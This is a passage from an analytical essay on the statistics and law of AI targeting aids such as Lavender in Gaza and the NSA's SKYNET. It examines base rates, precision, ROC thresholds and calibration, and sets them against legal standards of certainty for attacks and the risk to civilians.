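So precision is the most plausible reading, but it is doubtful that 90% held for the full list. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, which is more than the estimated strength of Hamas's military wing and 95% of the 35,000 assumed here. Software that found 95% of the fighters and flagged only 0.16% of everyone else would separate the two groups much better than the invented aid does (a d′ of about 4.6 instead of 3). This is possible, but it seems more likely that precision was lower when the list was longest, or that the checkers counted a wider class of people than fighters as correct.

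There is direct testimony for both explanations. One officer told +972 Magazine that they were under constant pressure to bring more targets, and that on days without enough they attacked at a lower threshold. He said the number of names kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, in which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck and the prime minister asked why it wasn't 5,000. The army said it had struck 15,000 targets of all kinds by day 35, but how many came from Lavender is unknown.

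In the invented town, lowering the threshold from 2.9 to 1.72 lengthens the list from 1,800 names to 6,860. Of the 5,060 added names, about 1,080 belong to fighters and 3,980 to civilians, a precision of 21%. If an army has already attacked the people on the shorter list, only the added names are left to attack. Staff who relied on a sample checked at the higher threshold would still estimate the precision at 90%.

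The other explanation is that the label was a proxy. The reported check tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, including its police and civil defence. A source who worked with the data scientists said that they used "Hamas operative" loosely and trained Lavender partly on data from employees of the Internal Security Ministry. Another said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the software flagged civil defence workers and police officers. If 12% of the correctly flagged people had no combat role, as in the payroll example, the share of flags that pointed to fighters would be 0.9 × 0.88, or 79%. About 7,700 names would then be wrong instead of 3,700.

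The label can also harm civilians other than those it misdescribes. The same source argued that training Lavender on civil defence workers led it to select for civilian patterns of communication, so it would also flag other civilians who communicate that way. That would raise the false-positive rate across the whole population.

Statistical error in the sample is a smaller problem. If the staff checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 86% to 93%, or between 2,600 and 5,100 wrong names on a list of 37,000. It is unclear whether the check would have caught the mistake that one officer called the most common, in which a fighter had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, so the name was correct but the person in the house was someone else.

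People now cite the figure without any of these conditions. For example, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian practices, attributes to Lavender a "10% identification error margin". If that means a tenth of the flags, 3,700 people would be wrongly listed. If it means a tenth of the fighters, 3,500 would be missed, and if it means a tenth of the civilians, more than 226,000 would be wrongly listed.

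### Fifty-five million phones in Pakistan

The public has a figure for Lavender that is probably its precision, but no false-positive rate. SKYNET, an earlier American system, has a published false-positive rate but no published precision. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of slides that the US National Security Agency (NSA) prepared in June 2012. The system scored about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan by how closely their calls and movements resembled those of couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders.

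The NSA tested its software on seven phones that belonged to known couriers. It held back each phone in turn, trained the software on the others, and compared the held-back phone's score with those of 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which it assumed all belonged to non-targets. At a threshold that found half of the couriers, the false-positive rate was 0.18%. It fell to 0.008% when the analysts added training data from phone numbers in intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

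Both false-positive rates are low, but they apply to millions of phones. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculates that 0.18% of 55 million is about 99,000 people. The lower rate still gives 4,400. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on the number of couriers, which the slides don't estimate. If there were 1,000, SKYNET would find 500 of them, and about 10% of its flags would be correct at the lower false-positive rate and 0.5% at the higher. If there were only 100, precision would be about 1% even at the lower rate.

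The slides include one result that comes close to measuring precision. Of the 100 phones with the highest scores, six were already under NSA surveillance, compared with 0.13 expected from a random choice of 100. The NSA correctly presents this as a 46-fold improvement, but the share is still only 6%. A phone under surveillance also need not belong to a courier, and nobody knows how many of the other 94 did.

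One of the highest scores went to a phone that the NSA attributed to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. Nextgov points out that he often travelled to conflict areas to report, and a reporter who visits militants for interviews may move much like a courier.

The test provided little evidence. A rate of 0.008% among 100,000 phones is eight phones, and seven couriers are too few to tell a detection rate of 30% from one of 70%. According to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, the data scientist Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how the agency trained the algorithm. The claim in that title goes well beyond the slides, which are about finding couriers and don't mention strikes. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really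 killing thousands of innocent people?* concluded that it probably wasn't.

### Who estimates the base rate

In war, the base rate is usually an intelligence service's guess. The officer who explained why Israel had built Lavender told +972 Magazine that before the war it did not routinely track junior operatives and so did not know who they were. The people who estimated the group at 25,000 to 30,000 therefore could not name most of its members.

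An error in the estimated number of fighters leads to an error in the expected precision. At a threshold of 1.72 in the town, an officer who believes there are 6,000 fighters will expect 57% of the flags to be correct. The expected share is 39% if there are really 3,000 fighters and 24% if there are 1,500. The service that makes the estimate often also runs the aid, so a high estimate of the enemy's strength or a broad definition of who counts as a fighter makes its own list look more accurate.

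The estimate of the number of civilians can also be wrong. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of an Israeli military website that divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched ten-year-old census data. If the population has since grown by a fifth or a quarter, this error affects precision far less than a doubling or halving of the number of fighters would.

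The way such aids learn makes the base rate hard to avoid. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, Rehak explains that Lavender used positive-unlabelled learning. The software gets a few confirmed members of armed groups as examples and compares everyone else with them, but nobody has established which of the others are civilians.

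Suppose the army in the invented town has confirmed 500 of the 3,000 fighters. The other 2,500 are among the 99,500 people without a label. At a threshold of 2.9, the aid flags about 1,350 of these hidden fighters and 180 civilians. Testers who treat everyone without a label as a civilian, as the NSA did with its random phones, will count 1,530 false alarms and report a false-positive rate of 1.5%, eight times the true one. To correct the rate, they would need to know how many fighters were hidden, which amounts to knowing the base rate. The mistake makes the aid look worse than it is, but testers who over-correct by assuming that most of those flagged were undiscovered fighters will make it look better than it is.

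Checking a random sample of flags, as the Israeli staff reportedly did, avoids the problem because it measures precision directly. It is the better method if the checkers have good independent evidence about each person. But the result holds only for the threshold, place and week of the sample, so they have to repeat the check whenever one of these changes.

### Filters for "military-age males"

Armies can raise the base rate by examining fewer people, for example only men of military age. Suppose the town has 35,000 of them, including all 3,000 fighters. The base rate then rises from 3% to 8.6%. If the aid flagged 4.3% of the civilian men, as it does of civilians generally, it would list 2,700 fighters and about 1,370 civilians at the lower threshold, and precision would rise from 39% to 66%.

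The real gain from the filter would probably be much smaller. Young men are more likely than older women to have a fighter among their phone contacts, so they probably make up most of the wrong flags already. If 3,500 of the 4,160 wrongly flagged civilians are men of military age, the filter removes only 660 people, and precision rises to 44%. The false-positive rate among the men is then about 11%. An army that combined the 4.3% rate measured on all adults with the base rate for young men would overstate the filter's benefit, because the aid had already left most women and older men unflagged.

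According to the +972 Magazine report, the officers' only check on names from Lavender was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Wolf describes this check as a reported precaution at the classification stage. It can catch flags on women, which are almost certainly wrong, but not flags on a male police officer, a fighter's brother, or a man who shares a fighter's name, which are the kinds of mistake the officers described.

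Sex and age are also very weak evidence of whether an attacker may strike someone. In the filtered town, 32,000 of the 35,000 men, or 91%, are civilians. Elliott imagines a model with three attributes: fighting age, male, and connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. He argues that such a model would give an analyst little evidence of whether a person is a lawful target, and that killing on its output alone would be reckless and criminal.

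The same category does more harm when an army uses it to check its own flags. Suppose the staff who check the list in the town count every man of military age as a correct flag. They will accept the 2,700 fighters and the 3,500 civilian men, and report that 6,200 of 6,860 flags, or 90%, were correct, although the true figure is still 39%.

### When fighters die and civilians flee

Base rates change during a campaign, sometimes within days. Suppose that two thirds of the town's fighters are killed, surrender or leave, and that the civilians stay. With the threshold still at 1.72, the same aid now flags 900 fighters and the same 4,160 civilians, and precision falls from 39% to 18%. At 2.9 it falls from 90% to 75%. The list at the lower threshold shrinks only from 6,860 names to 5,060, so its length gives an officer hardly any warning that the fighters have gone. As an operation succeeds, an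 aid that worked well in the first week can therefore become much more dangerous to civilians.

If civilians flee and the fighters stay, precision rises. With 30,000 civilians left in the town, precision would be 68% at the lower threshold and 97% at the higher one. One of Abraham's sources made a similar point about northern Gaza, saying there were fewer uninvolved people there by the time Israeli brigades entered. On 13 October 2023, the Israeli army had ordered more than a million people to leave the north within 24 hours.

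Whether an attacker may rely on this depends on how he counts the people who remain. The Israeli army reportedly monitored the evacuation by tracking more than a million mobile phones. Human Rights Watch objects that power cuts and damage to the phone network made this data less accurate, and that commanders could wrongly conclude that few civilians were left. If 30,000 civilians remain in the town but only 10,000 still have a working phone, an officer who counts phones will expect 86% of the flags at the lower threshold to be correct, but only 68% will be.

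Displacement can also change the false-positive rate. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 lists frequent changes of phone and address among the signs that could raise a person's score. Displaced families change both, and one of the officers said that in war Palestinians change phones all the time. If displacement raises the scores of the town's civilians by half a standard deviation while the fighters' scores stay the same, the strict threshold flags about 800 civilians instead of 180. If two thirds of the fighters have also left, only about 540 of some 1,340 flags are correct, and precision falls from 90% to 40%.

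## How sure an attacker must be

The certainty threshold is how probable it must be that a target is lawful before an attacker may strike. Additional Protocol I does not specify it, and the diplomats who negotiated the treaty in the 1970s debated the point without settling it. Few lawyers would defend striking someone merely because he is on a targeting aid's list if only 40% of the people on it are fighters, but lawyers disagree when the figure is 90%.

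### The formulas in use

Courts, governments and expert groups have since tried to put the threshold into words. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) collects many of these wordings, and Adil Haque's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Just Security) compares several national ones.

| Wording | Who uses it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief | The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general | No attack on a person if it is not reasonable to believe, on the information the attacker has, that the person is a combatant |
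| Reasonable certainty | The US military, on cards for its soldiers in Iraq; Israel, in its account of the 2014 war in Gaza | Reasonable certainty that the target is a lawful one |
| Substantial doubt | Britain and France | The attacker treats a person as a civilian if substantial doubt remains after he has assessed the information, but this does not override his duty to protect his troops |
| Any doubt | The Netherlands and Spain | Any uncertainty is enough to protect a person |
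| Reasonable attacker | Experts who restated the law of air and missile warfare | No attack if the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back |
| Near certainty | The US government, for some strikes outside war zones | Near certainty about the target, and that no civilian will die |

The Dutch and Spanish wordings set a high, fixed threshold, while most others let it vary with the circumstances. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an attacker should be as certain as he reasonably can be, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to his own forces or to protected people.

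"Reasonable certainty" is a particularly flexible standard. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* argues that it can mean anything from clear and convincing evidence to nearly proof beyond reasonable doubt. It quotes John Merriam, a US Army lawyer, who thinks that an attacker may need to be almost certain at a headquarters with ample intelligence and time, while a soldier who has to decide quickly needs much less certainty. Aids that score a whole population are mostly used by headquarters, where Merriam's view would require the most certainty.

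### Changes in the American rules

The US Defense Department's 2015 *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law presumed civilian status, but the department reversed this position in 2023. Commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. They may still attack with some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible steps to verify the target.

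In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), published in West Point's commentary series Articles of War, Schmitt welcomed the change. He thinks doubt alone never barred an attack, and that the hard question is still when it becomes unreasonable to go ahead. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, objected in the same series. They point out that the Protocol protects people "in case of doubt", whereas the manual tells soldiers to presume civilian status even where nobody has any doubt. They fear that soldiers will hesitate. Their objection has some force on a front line between two uniformed armies, but little for an aid that scans a town where 97 adults in 100 are civilians, because the base rate there already supports the manual's presumption.

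The stricter rules for strikes outside recognised war zones are policy, so a president can change them. President Obama's 2013 guidance required near certainty that the person was the lawful target, that the target was at the place of the strike, and that no non-combatant would be hurt. President Trump's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) kept the requirement of near certainty that no non-combatant would be hurt. The government blacked out the standard for the target's presence in the published text, but press reports at the time said it had dropped to reasonable certainty. President Biden's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* (2022) required near certainty that the person was a member of a listed terrorist group.

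According to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and reinstated the 2017 principles. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, then signed a directive that relaxed oversight of strikes and widened the range of people commanders may target. On 2 March 2026, two days into the campaign against Iran, Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that he had by then replaced the senior lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians.

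The loss of Biden's wording matters for targeting aids because an attacker can be nearly certain that the man in the house is the man on the list, even if whoever listed him was less sure that he belonged there. Just Security makes this point about the earlier rules, and the 2022 memorandum addressed it by requiring near certainty of membership itself. The published parts of the 2017 principles contain no equivalent requirement. The legal minimum still applies when a policy ends.

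### Schmitt and Schauss's balance

Schmitt, a professor of international law, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, reject a fixed threshold of certainty. Their argument has four steps.

1. States have always attacked some targets about which they had some doubt, so doubt alone cannot make an attack unlawful.
2. The rules on attacks balance military necessity against humanity. Proportionality does this openly. It may allow heavy civilian losses for a very large advantage, and it may forbid light ones for a small advantage.
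3. When an attacker is unsure what he is aiming at, the concern of humanity is that he will hit a civilian. Military necessity is what he stands to gain if he is right.
4. The more valuable the target would be, the more doubt the attacker may therefore accept.

They write the result as an inequality. An attack is lawful if

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

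Schmitt and Schauss treat the probability of achieving the intended effect as the product of the probability that the target is what the attacker thinks it is, the probability that the weapon destroys it, and the degree to which its destruction brings about the effect. They treat the probability of unintended harm as the probability of misidentification times the probability that the weapon destroys what it hits. They offer these formulas as a way of thinking about uncertainty, put no numbers into them, and stress that nobody should apply them mechanically.

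A little algebra turns the inequality into a threshold. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, C the cost of a wrong strike and M the cost of missing a real target, which is the effect the attacker gives up by holding fire. If the weapon is equally likely to kill in either case, that factor cancels. Holding fire then has an expected cost of p × M and striking an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, so the attacker should strike when

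p > C ÷ (C + M)

If a wrong strike is as bad as a missed target, the threshold for attacking is 50% confidence that the target is lawful. The threshold rises to 90% if a wrong strike is nine times as bad, and to 99% if it is 99 times as bad.

The factors that Schmitt and Schauss multiply can change the threshold a lot. Suppose that the value of killing an insurgent commander (M) is four times the harm of a wrong strike (C), so that the threshold is 20%. If his group would replace him so quickly that killing him had only a quarter of that value, M would equal C and the threshold would rise to 50%. A bomb that has an even chance of wrecking a hardened bunker will almost certainly wreck a house that the attacker has mistaken for one. If M and C are otherwise equal, this difference raises the threshold from 50% to 67%.

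Under the formula, an attacker also needs to be more certain about a junior fighter than about a commander. Schmitt and Schauss observe that the same doubt might be acceptable for a strike on enemy command and control and unacceptable for one on a lower-level fighter. Israeli officers said that their army built Lavender to find junior operatives. A list of junior operatives needs a high threshold even on the approach most generous to attackers, because each correct strike gains little.

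Schmitt and Schauss treat the deaths of bystanders separately, under proportionality. But bombing a man at home kills his family whether or not he is a fighter. If B is the harm of those deaths, including it raises the threshold to (C + B) ÷ (C + M). With M four times C, the attacker must be 20% sure that a man alone is a fighter, and 60% sure if two relatives are in the house and each of their deaths counts as much as his would if he were a civilian. If B is at least as large as M, no degree of certainty is enough.

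### Haque's floor

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, attacks this whole family of views, which he calls the Balancing Approach.

1. Killing an innocent person is morally worse than letting one die, and killing intentionally is worse than killing as a side effect.
2. Balancing ignores both differences. It weighs the person who may die in the strike against those who may die if a fighter lives, as if the attacker had the same responsibility for each.
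3. It therefore permits soldiers to kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians, provided that the stakes are high enough.
4. No acceptable rule would permit that, so there must be a floor. A soldier may not intentionally kill someone unless he reasonably believes that the person is a combatant.
5. Above the floor, the certainty he needs varies with the costs of error, but the difference between killing and letting die raises it further.

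The formula confirms the third step, because the threshold falls below one half whenever M is larger than C. If M is four times C, the threshold is 20%, and an attacker who follows it can strike a person who is four times as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. If M is nineteen times C, because the suspected bomb-maker might kill nineteen people, the threshold is 5%.

The two sides disagree about whether to use proportionality as a model. Proportionality concerns civilians who die because they are near a target. Schmitt and Schauss apply its logic to the person being targeted, whom the attacker is trying to kill. A defender of balancing could reply that the attacker does not intend to kill a civilian, only someone he hopes is a fighter. That reply seems weak when the attacker thinks the person is probably not a fighter.

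Schmitt and Schauss answer that their framework is closer to existing law than Haque's, which borrows from moral philosophy. But the Galić judgment, which Schmitt cites with approval, also requires a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, and it is hard to see how an attacker could reasonably believe this if he thinks the person is 80% likely to be a civilian. In 2016 Schmitt, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman urged the Defense Department to recognise a presumption of civilian status wherever the preponderance of the evidence points that way. Under such a rule, the threshold cannot fall below one half, however valuable the target. Haque's objection therefore seems correct against pure balancing, but balancing still has a large role above one half.

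Haque also varies the certainty required, depending on the threat. Schmitt and Schauss summarise his example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents, which is the highest of Haque's levels. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, he need only be reasonably confident. If they seem about to attack many more, reasonable belief is enough. Haque later defined this minimum more exactly as a clear preponderance of reliable evidence. The evidence that the target is lawful must clearly outweigh the evidence that it is protected, and it must be solid enough to justify a belief at all.

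Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, accepts a floor but replaces reasonable belief with the preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary standard in civil trials, which means more likely than not. She argues that relying on what soldiers believe creates conceptual and practical problems, and that her standard weighs the right values without adding up persons. In the formula, a threshold of one half means that a wrong strike and a missed target count as equally bad, one life against one, however many people the fighter might go on to kill.

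Ferzan also disputes the extra weight that Haque gives to killing over letting die, which raises the threshold above the floor. She argues that this counts the same moral difference twice, and that the difference would deserve little weight anyway because soldiers owe special duties to one another. If killing counts three times as heavily as letting die, a threshold of 50% becomes 75%. With Ferzan's floor alone, an army could strike a hundred people who were each 51% likely to be fighters and expect to kill 49 civilians.

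The law professor Geoffrey Corn takes a middle position, borrowing the graded standards that American courts apply to police searches. He would require reasonable suspicion for soldiers and military equipment, probable cause for objects that normally serve civilians, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who may be taking part in hostilities. Away from active fighting, he would require something like clear and convincing proof. His lower standards are easier to defend for a tank than for a person whom software has picked out of a civilian population.

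### From costs to a point on the ROC curve

The same two costs determine where on the ROC curve an aid should operate. Let π be the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. The expected cost per person examined is

π × (1 − D) × M + (1 − π) × F × C

Lowering the threshold slightly raises D by a small amount and F by another. The extra detections save π × M for each unit of D, and the extra wrong flags cost (1 − π) × C for each unit of F. It pays to go on lowering the threshold until the two are equal, which happens where the slope of the curve is

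slope = ((1 − π) ÷ π) × (C ÷ M)

This is the certainty threshold in another form. The slope at a given score is the share of fighters with that score divided by the share of civilians with it. Multiplying the slope by the starting odds gives the odds that a person with exactly that score is a fighter. At the best operating point, those odds equal C ÷ M. The results for the aid in the invented town, where the starting odds are 3 to 97, are as follows.

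| Costs | Certainty threshold | Slope | Score threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M is 9 times C | 10% | 3.6 | 1.93 | 2,580 | 2,620 |
| M is 4 times C | 20% | 8.1 | 2.20 | 2,370 | 1,360 |
| C equals M | 50% | 32 | 2.66 | 1,900 | 380 |
| C is 9 times M | 90% | 291 | 3.39 | 1,040 | 34 |
| C is 99 times M | 99% | 3,200 | 4.19 | 350 | 1 |

In the top row, an army that places a very high value on each fighter ends up with a list made up mostly of civilians. In the bottom row, an army spares almost every civilian but misses nearly nine in ten fighters.

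An army can also start from the precision it wants and work out how many civilians the aid may flag. If τ is the share of flags that must be correct, rearranging Bayes' theorem gives

highest false-positive rate = D × (π ÷ (1 − π)) × ((1 − τ) ÷ τ)

The next table assumes that the aid finds 90% of the fighters. The 50% column corresponds to a bare preponderance, and the other two are possible readings of "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty". The law does not contain any of these three thresholds.

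| Fighters among the people examined | 50% of flags correct | 90% of flags correct | 99% of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 4.3% | 0.39% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| 3% (the town) | 2.8% | 0.31% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.10% | 0.009% |
| 0.3% | 0.27% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.0009% |

These rates allow about 2,700, 300 and 27 wrong flags among the town's 97,000 civilians. The permissible rate of wrong flags falls in proportion to the detection rate, so an aid that finds only 45% of the fighters may wrongly flag half as many civilians as one that finds 90%.

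The NSA's SKYNET shows how demanding the lower rows are. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones it scored belonged to couriers, even a 50% threshold would have required a false-positive rate of about 0.0009%, roughly a ninth of the best rate the NSA measured.

### An average and a single attack

The table of permissible rates describes whole lists, but the Protocol protects each person whose status is in doubt. At a score threshold of 2.9, the town's list has 1,800 names, and 90% of them are correct. A person who scored 8 is almost certainly a fighter, but one who scored exactly 2.9 has only a 67% chance of being one. That is because a score of 2.9 is about 67 times as common among fighters as among civilians, and the starting odds that a person is a fighter are 3 to 97.

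About 720 of the 1,800 people on the list scored below 3.39, the score at which an individual's probability of being a fighter reaches 90%. Roughly 575 of them are fighters and 145 are civilians. If the law required 90% certainty for each attack, an officer who relied on the list's average would break it in two cases out of five. To comply, he would have to raise the score threshold to 3.39, which would shorten the list to about 1,040 fighters and 34 civilians, a precision of 97%.

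Even the probability for a given score is an average over everyone with that score. Suppose that 200 of the 1,800 people on the list are taxi drivers, who phone many strangers, and that 120 of them are civilians. Only 40% of the flags on taxi drivers are then correct, although the list as a whole is still 90% correct. An officer who can see from the file that the man drives a taxi, and knows how badly the aid does with taxi drivers, cannot reasonably rely on the 90%. The legal test of his decision depends on the information reasonably available to him, which includes the man's occupation and score.

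If an officer knows nothing about a person except that he is on the list, the aid's average error rate is the best estimate of the chance that he was listed wrongly. The average also matters when a commander decides whether to adopt the aid, because that one decision covers thousands of names. But it is not enough to justify a particular strike if the attacker has, or could easily get, information that distinguishes the person from the others on the list.

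An army can kill many civilians by mistake even when every attack meets the threshold. If it strikes 37,000 people, each of whom is 99% likely to be a fighter, it should expect to kill about 370 civilians. No rule caps that total, because proportionality does not count people whom the attacker has mistaken for targets, and the rule of doubt applies to one person at a time. A soldier cannot know which strike will be a mistake, but the commander who approves the method can predict fairly closely how many mistakes there will be, so he has a stronger reason than the soldier to look for a better method.

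### Whether a statistic can justify killing someone

Suppose a reliable informer reports that nineteen of the twenty men leaving a building are fighters and one is a cook, but he does not know which man is the cook. Each man then has a 95% probability of being a fighter. That exceeds every threshold in this section except near certainty and the Dutch and Spanish rule against any doubt. An attacker could therefore meet the other thresholds while shooting one of the men at random, with no evidence about which of them is the cook.

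Courts are often unwilling to find against someone on a bare statistic, even when it exceeds the standard of proof. Legal theorists call this the proof paradox. Suppose an attacker in war knows that nineteen of twenty men are fighters and the other is a civilian cook, but can't tell which is the cook. If the men stood close together, the attacker could probably strike the whole group lawfully, subject to proportionality, because the cook would be a bystander near nineteen fighters. Shooting one man at random would kill fewer people but be harder to defend, because the attacker would have to claim that this particular man was a lawful target.

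A serious argument against drawing this line is that all evidence is statistical in the end, including a uniform, which indicates a soldier only because civilians hardly ever wear one. A commander who ignored a sound 95% estimate and insisted on an eyewitness who was right 80% of the time would kill more civilians. On this view, only the error rate matters to the town's civilians, whatever kind of evidence the army relies on.

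The answer probably depends on whether the evidence would have looked different if the person had been a civilian. In the case of the twenty men, it would not. Haque applies a similar test to an American-led coalition strike in Mosul in September 2015, which destroyed two homes of the Razzo family and killed four people. The coalition had intelligence that the Islamic State was using a building on the same road. Drones filmed the homes for 95 minutes over three days and recorded unarmed men opening a gate for cars, which the analysts classed as "access control". The analysts saw no weapons, but reasoned that the group hid its weapons at such places.

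Haque objects that men opening a gate are as consistent with a family home as with a headquarters. In Bayesian terms, the observation is equally likely either way, so it leaves the odds unchanged. If the homes had a 10% chance of being military before the drones arrived, they still had a 10% chance after 95 minutes of watching. The duty to verify requires attackers to look for evidence that would be surprising if the target were civilian, but the coalition's analysts counted footage as support when it merely fitted their theory. Haque concludes that the strike violated the rule of doubt on any plausible reading, though he acknowledges that parts of the report remain secret.

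A flag from a targeting aid falls between the cases of the gate and the uniform. It depends on facts about the person, and at the strict threshold only 0.19% of civilians get one. But the probability that a flagged person is a fighter also depends on the base rate, which is a fact about his neighbours. A flag at the strict threshold in the town is as likely to be correct as one at the loose threshold around a barracks, where 30% of people are fighters, but it is far stronger evidence about the person. At these thresholds, a civilian near the barracks is about 23 times as likely to be flagged as a civilian in the town, and the two flags are equally likely to be correct only because the army counts living near the barracks as evidence that someone is a fighter.

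Analysts should consider where a person lives, but there is a strong case for requiring evidence about the individual as well as a high probability. Haque's minimum standard does this indirectly, because it requires evidence solid enough to support a belief, and an intelligence service's guess at a base rate is not solid. The rule of doubt also exists mainly to protect civilians who resemble fighters or live among them. Those civilians would get the least protection from it if an army based most of its certainty on where people live.

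### When an error rate makes a method indiscriminate

An aid might be so unreliable that using it would be unlawful whatever the target. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) asks whether an error rate of 50%, or of 70%, would make an autonomous weapon inherently indiscriminate, but leaves the question open. She is replying to Kevin Jon Heller, who expects such weapons to make fewer targeting mistakes than people. She writes that states and developers do not agree on how much error is tolerable, and that a rate measured on one sample may not hold in new circumstances.

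The figure could mean the share of flags that are wrong, which is the reading closest to Wolf's suggestion about indiscriminate attacks. That share depends on where an army uses the aid. At a score threshold of 1.72, 61% of the invented aid's flags are wrong in the town, but only 10% are wrong around the barracks. A single figure of this kind therefore cannot make such an aid inherently indiscriminate.

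An aid that flagged civilians at the same rate as fighters would fail everywhere, because a flag would not change the odds that a person was a fighter. Striking the people it flagged would be no better than striking people at random. Such an aid resembles a weapon that nobody can aim, which the Protocol bans outright. Almost any working aid would do better than random selection, including one that would be disastrous in the town.

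The minimum levels of certainty proposed by Haque and Ferzan set a more useful limit for a particular place. An attacker who knows that 70% of the flags in his area are wrong cannot reasonably believe, from a flag alone, that the person is a fighter. If 50% are wrong, the evidence is evenly balanced, which still falls short of Ferzan's preponderance and Haque's clear preponderance. Only pure balancing would let him strike, and only for a target of great value. It is uncertain whether a court would call such strikes indiscriminate or simply attacks on civilians, since each one aims at a specific person.

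These limits apply only to strikes based on the flag alone. Operators can correct a poor list by checking each name, but to raise the share of fighters on the town's list at the lower threshold from 39% to 90%, they would have to find and remove about 3,860 of the 4,160 civilians on it without removing any fighters.

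## Calibration

To compare a possible target with a certainty threshold, an officer needs a probability, and many aids produce a number that looks like one. Whether he can use it that way depends on its calibration. A score is calibrated if nine in ten of the people who score 90% are fighters, six in ten of those who score 60%, and so on. In symbols, with S for the score,

P(fighter | S = p) = p for every p

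Calibration is separate from the ability to rank people. Suppose an aid gave every adult in the invented town a score of 3%. It would be perfectly calibrated, because 3% of them are fighters, but it would be useless for telling fighters from civilians. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that any predictor that always outputs the base rate is perfectly calibrated. Another aid might give every fighter 2% and every civilian 1%. It would rank people perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 1, but its probabilities would be badly wrong. An officer who took them literally would attack nobody, even though a threshold of 1.5% would separate fighters from civilians without error.

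A ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot be used to tell whether they are calibrated. Changing the scores without changing their order leaves the curve the same.

### Measuring calibration

Testers check calibration by grouping people by score and counting the fighters in each group. Suppose an aid gives each adult in a town one of four scores, and someone later establishes which of them were fighters.

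| Score | Adults | Fighters expected from the score | Actual fighters | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92,000 | 920 | 1,104 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 5,800 | 580 | 696 | 12% |
| 50% | 1,200 | 600 | 600 | 50% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 600 | 60% |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3% |

A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the actual share on the vertical axis. A calibrated aid's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Here three points lie on or near the diagonal, and the fourth is 30 percentage points below it.

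The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between score and actual share, weighted by the size of each group:

0.92 × 0.2 + 0.058 × 2 + 0.012 × 0 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.6 percentage points

An officer who attacks everyone who scores 90% will expect to hit 100 civilians and will hit 400, even though the aid's average error is only 0.6 points and it predicts the total number of fighters exactly. The average error is small because only one adult in a hundred has the top score, but only top scores lead to attacks. The aid that gives everyone 3% is better by this measure, with an average error of zero.

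The Brier score avoids that last problem. It is the average squared difference between the aid's score and the outcome, where a fighter counts as 1 and a civilian as 0, and lower is better. The aid in the table gets 0.0234, which is better than the 0.0291 for an aid that gives everyone 3%, because it helps tell fighters from civilians. But the Brier score barely reflects the fault that matters here. Correcting the aid's top score from 90% to 60% would only reduce its Brier score to 0.0225.

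Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add that the measured calibration error depends on how testers group the scores. Suppose 500 people score 82% and 490 of them are fighters, while another 500 score 98% and only 410 are. If testers put all 1,000 in one group, the average score and the actual share of fighters are both 90%, so the measured error is zero, even though the higher-scoring people are less likely to be fighters.

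Image researchers also tend to measure the software's confidence in whichever label it chose. In the town, that would mostly show how well the aid recognises civilians. Figures useful to a commander would cover only the people above the attack threshold and give their number, their average score and the share who were really fighters. Such figures are rare. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers presenting models for satellite and aerial images and found no measure of calibration in any of them.

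### Correcting for a new base rate

Developers often test on sets with as many targets as non-targets, because a set in which targets were rare would contain too few examples of them. A score calibrated on a balanced set is far too high in a town where targets are rare.

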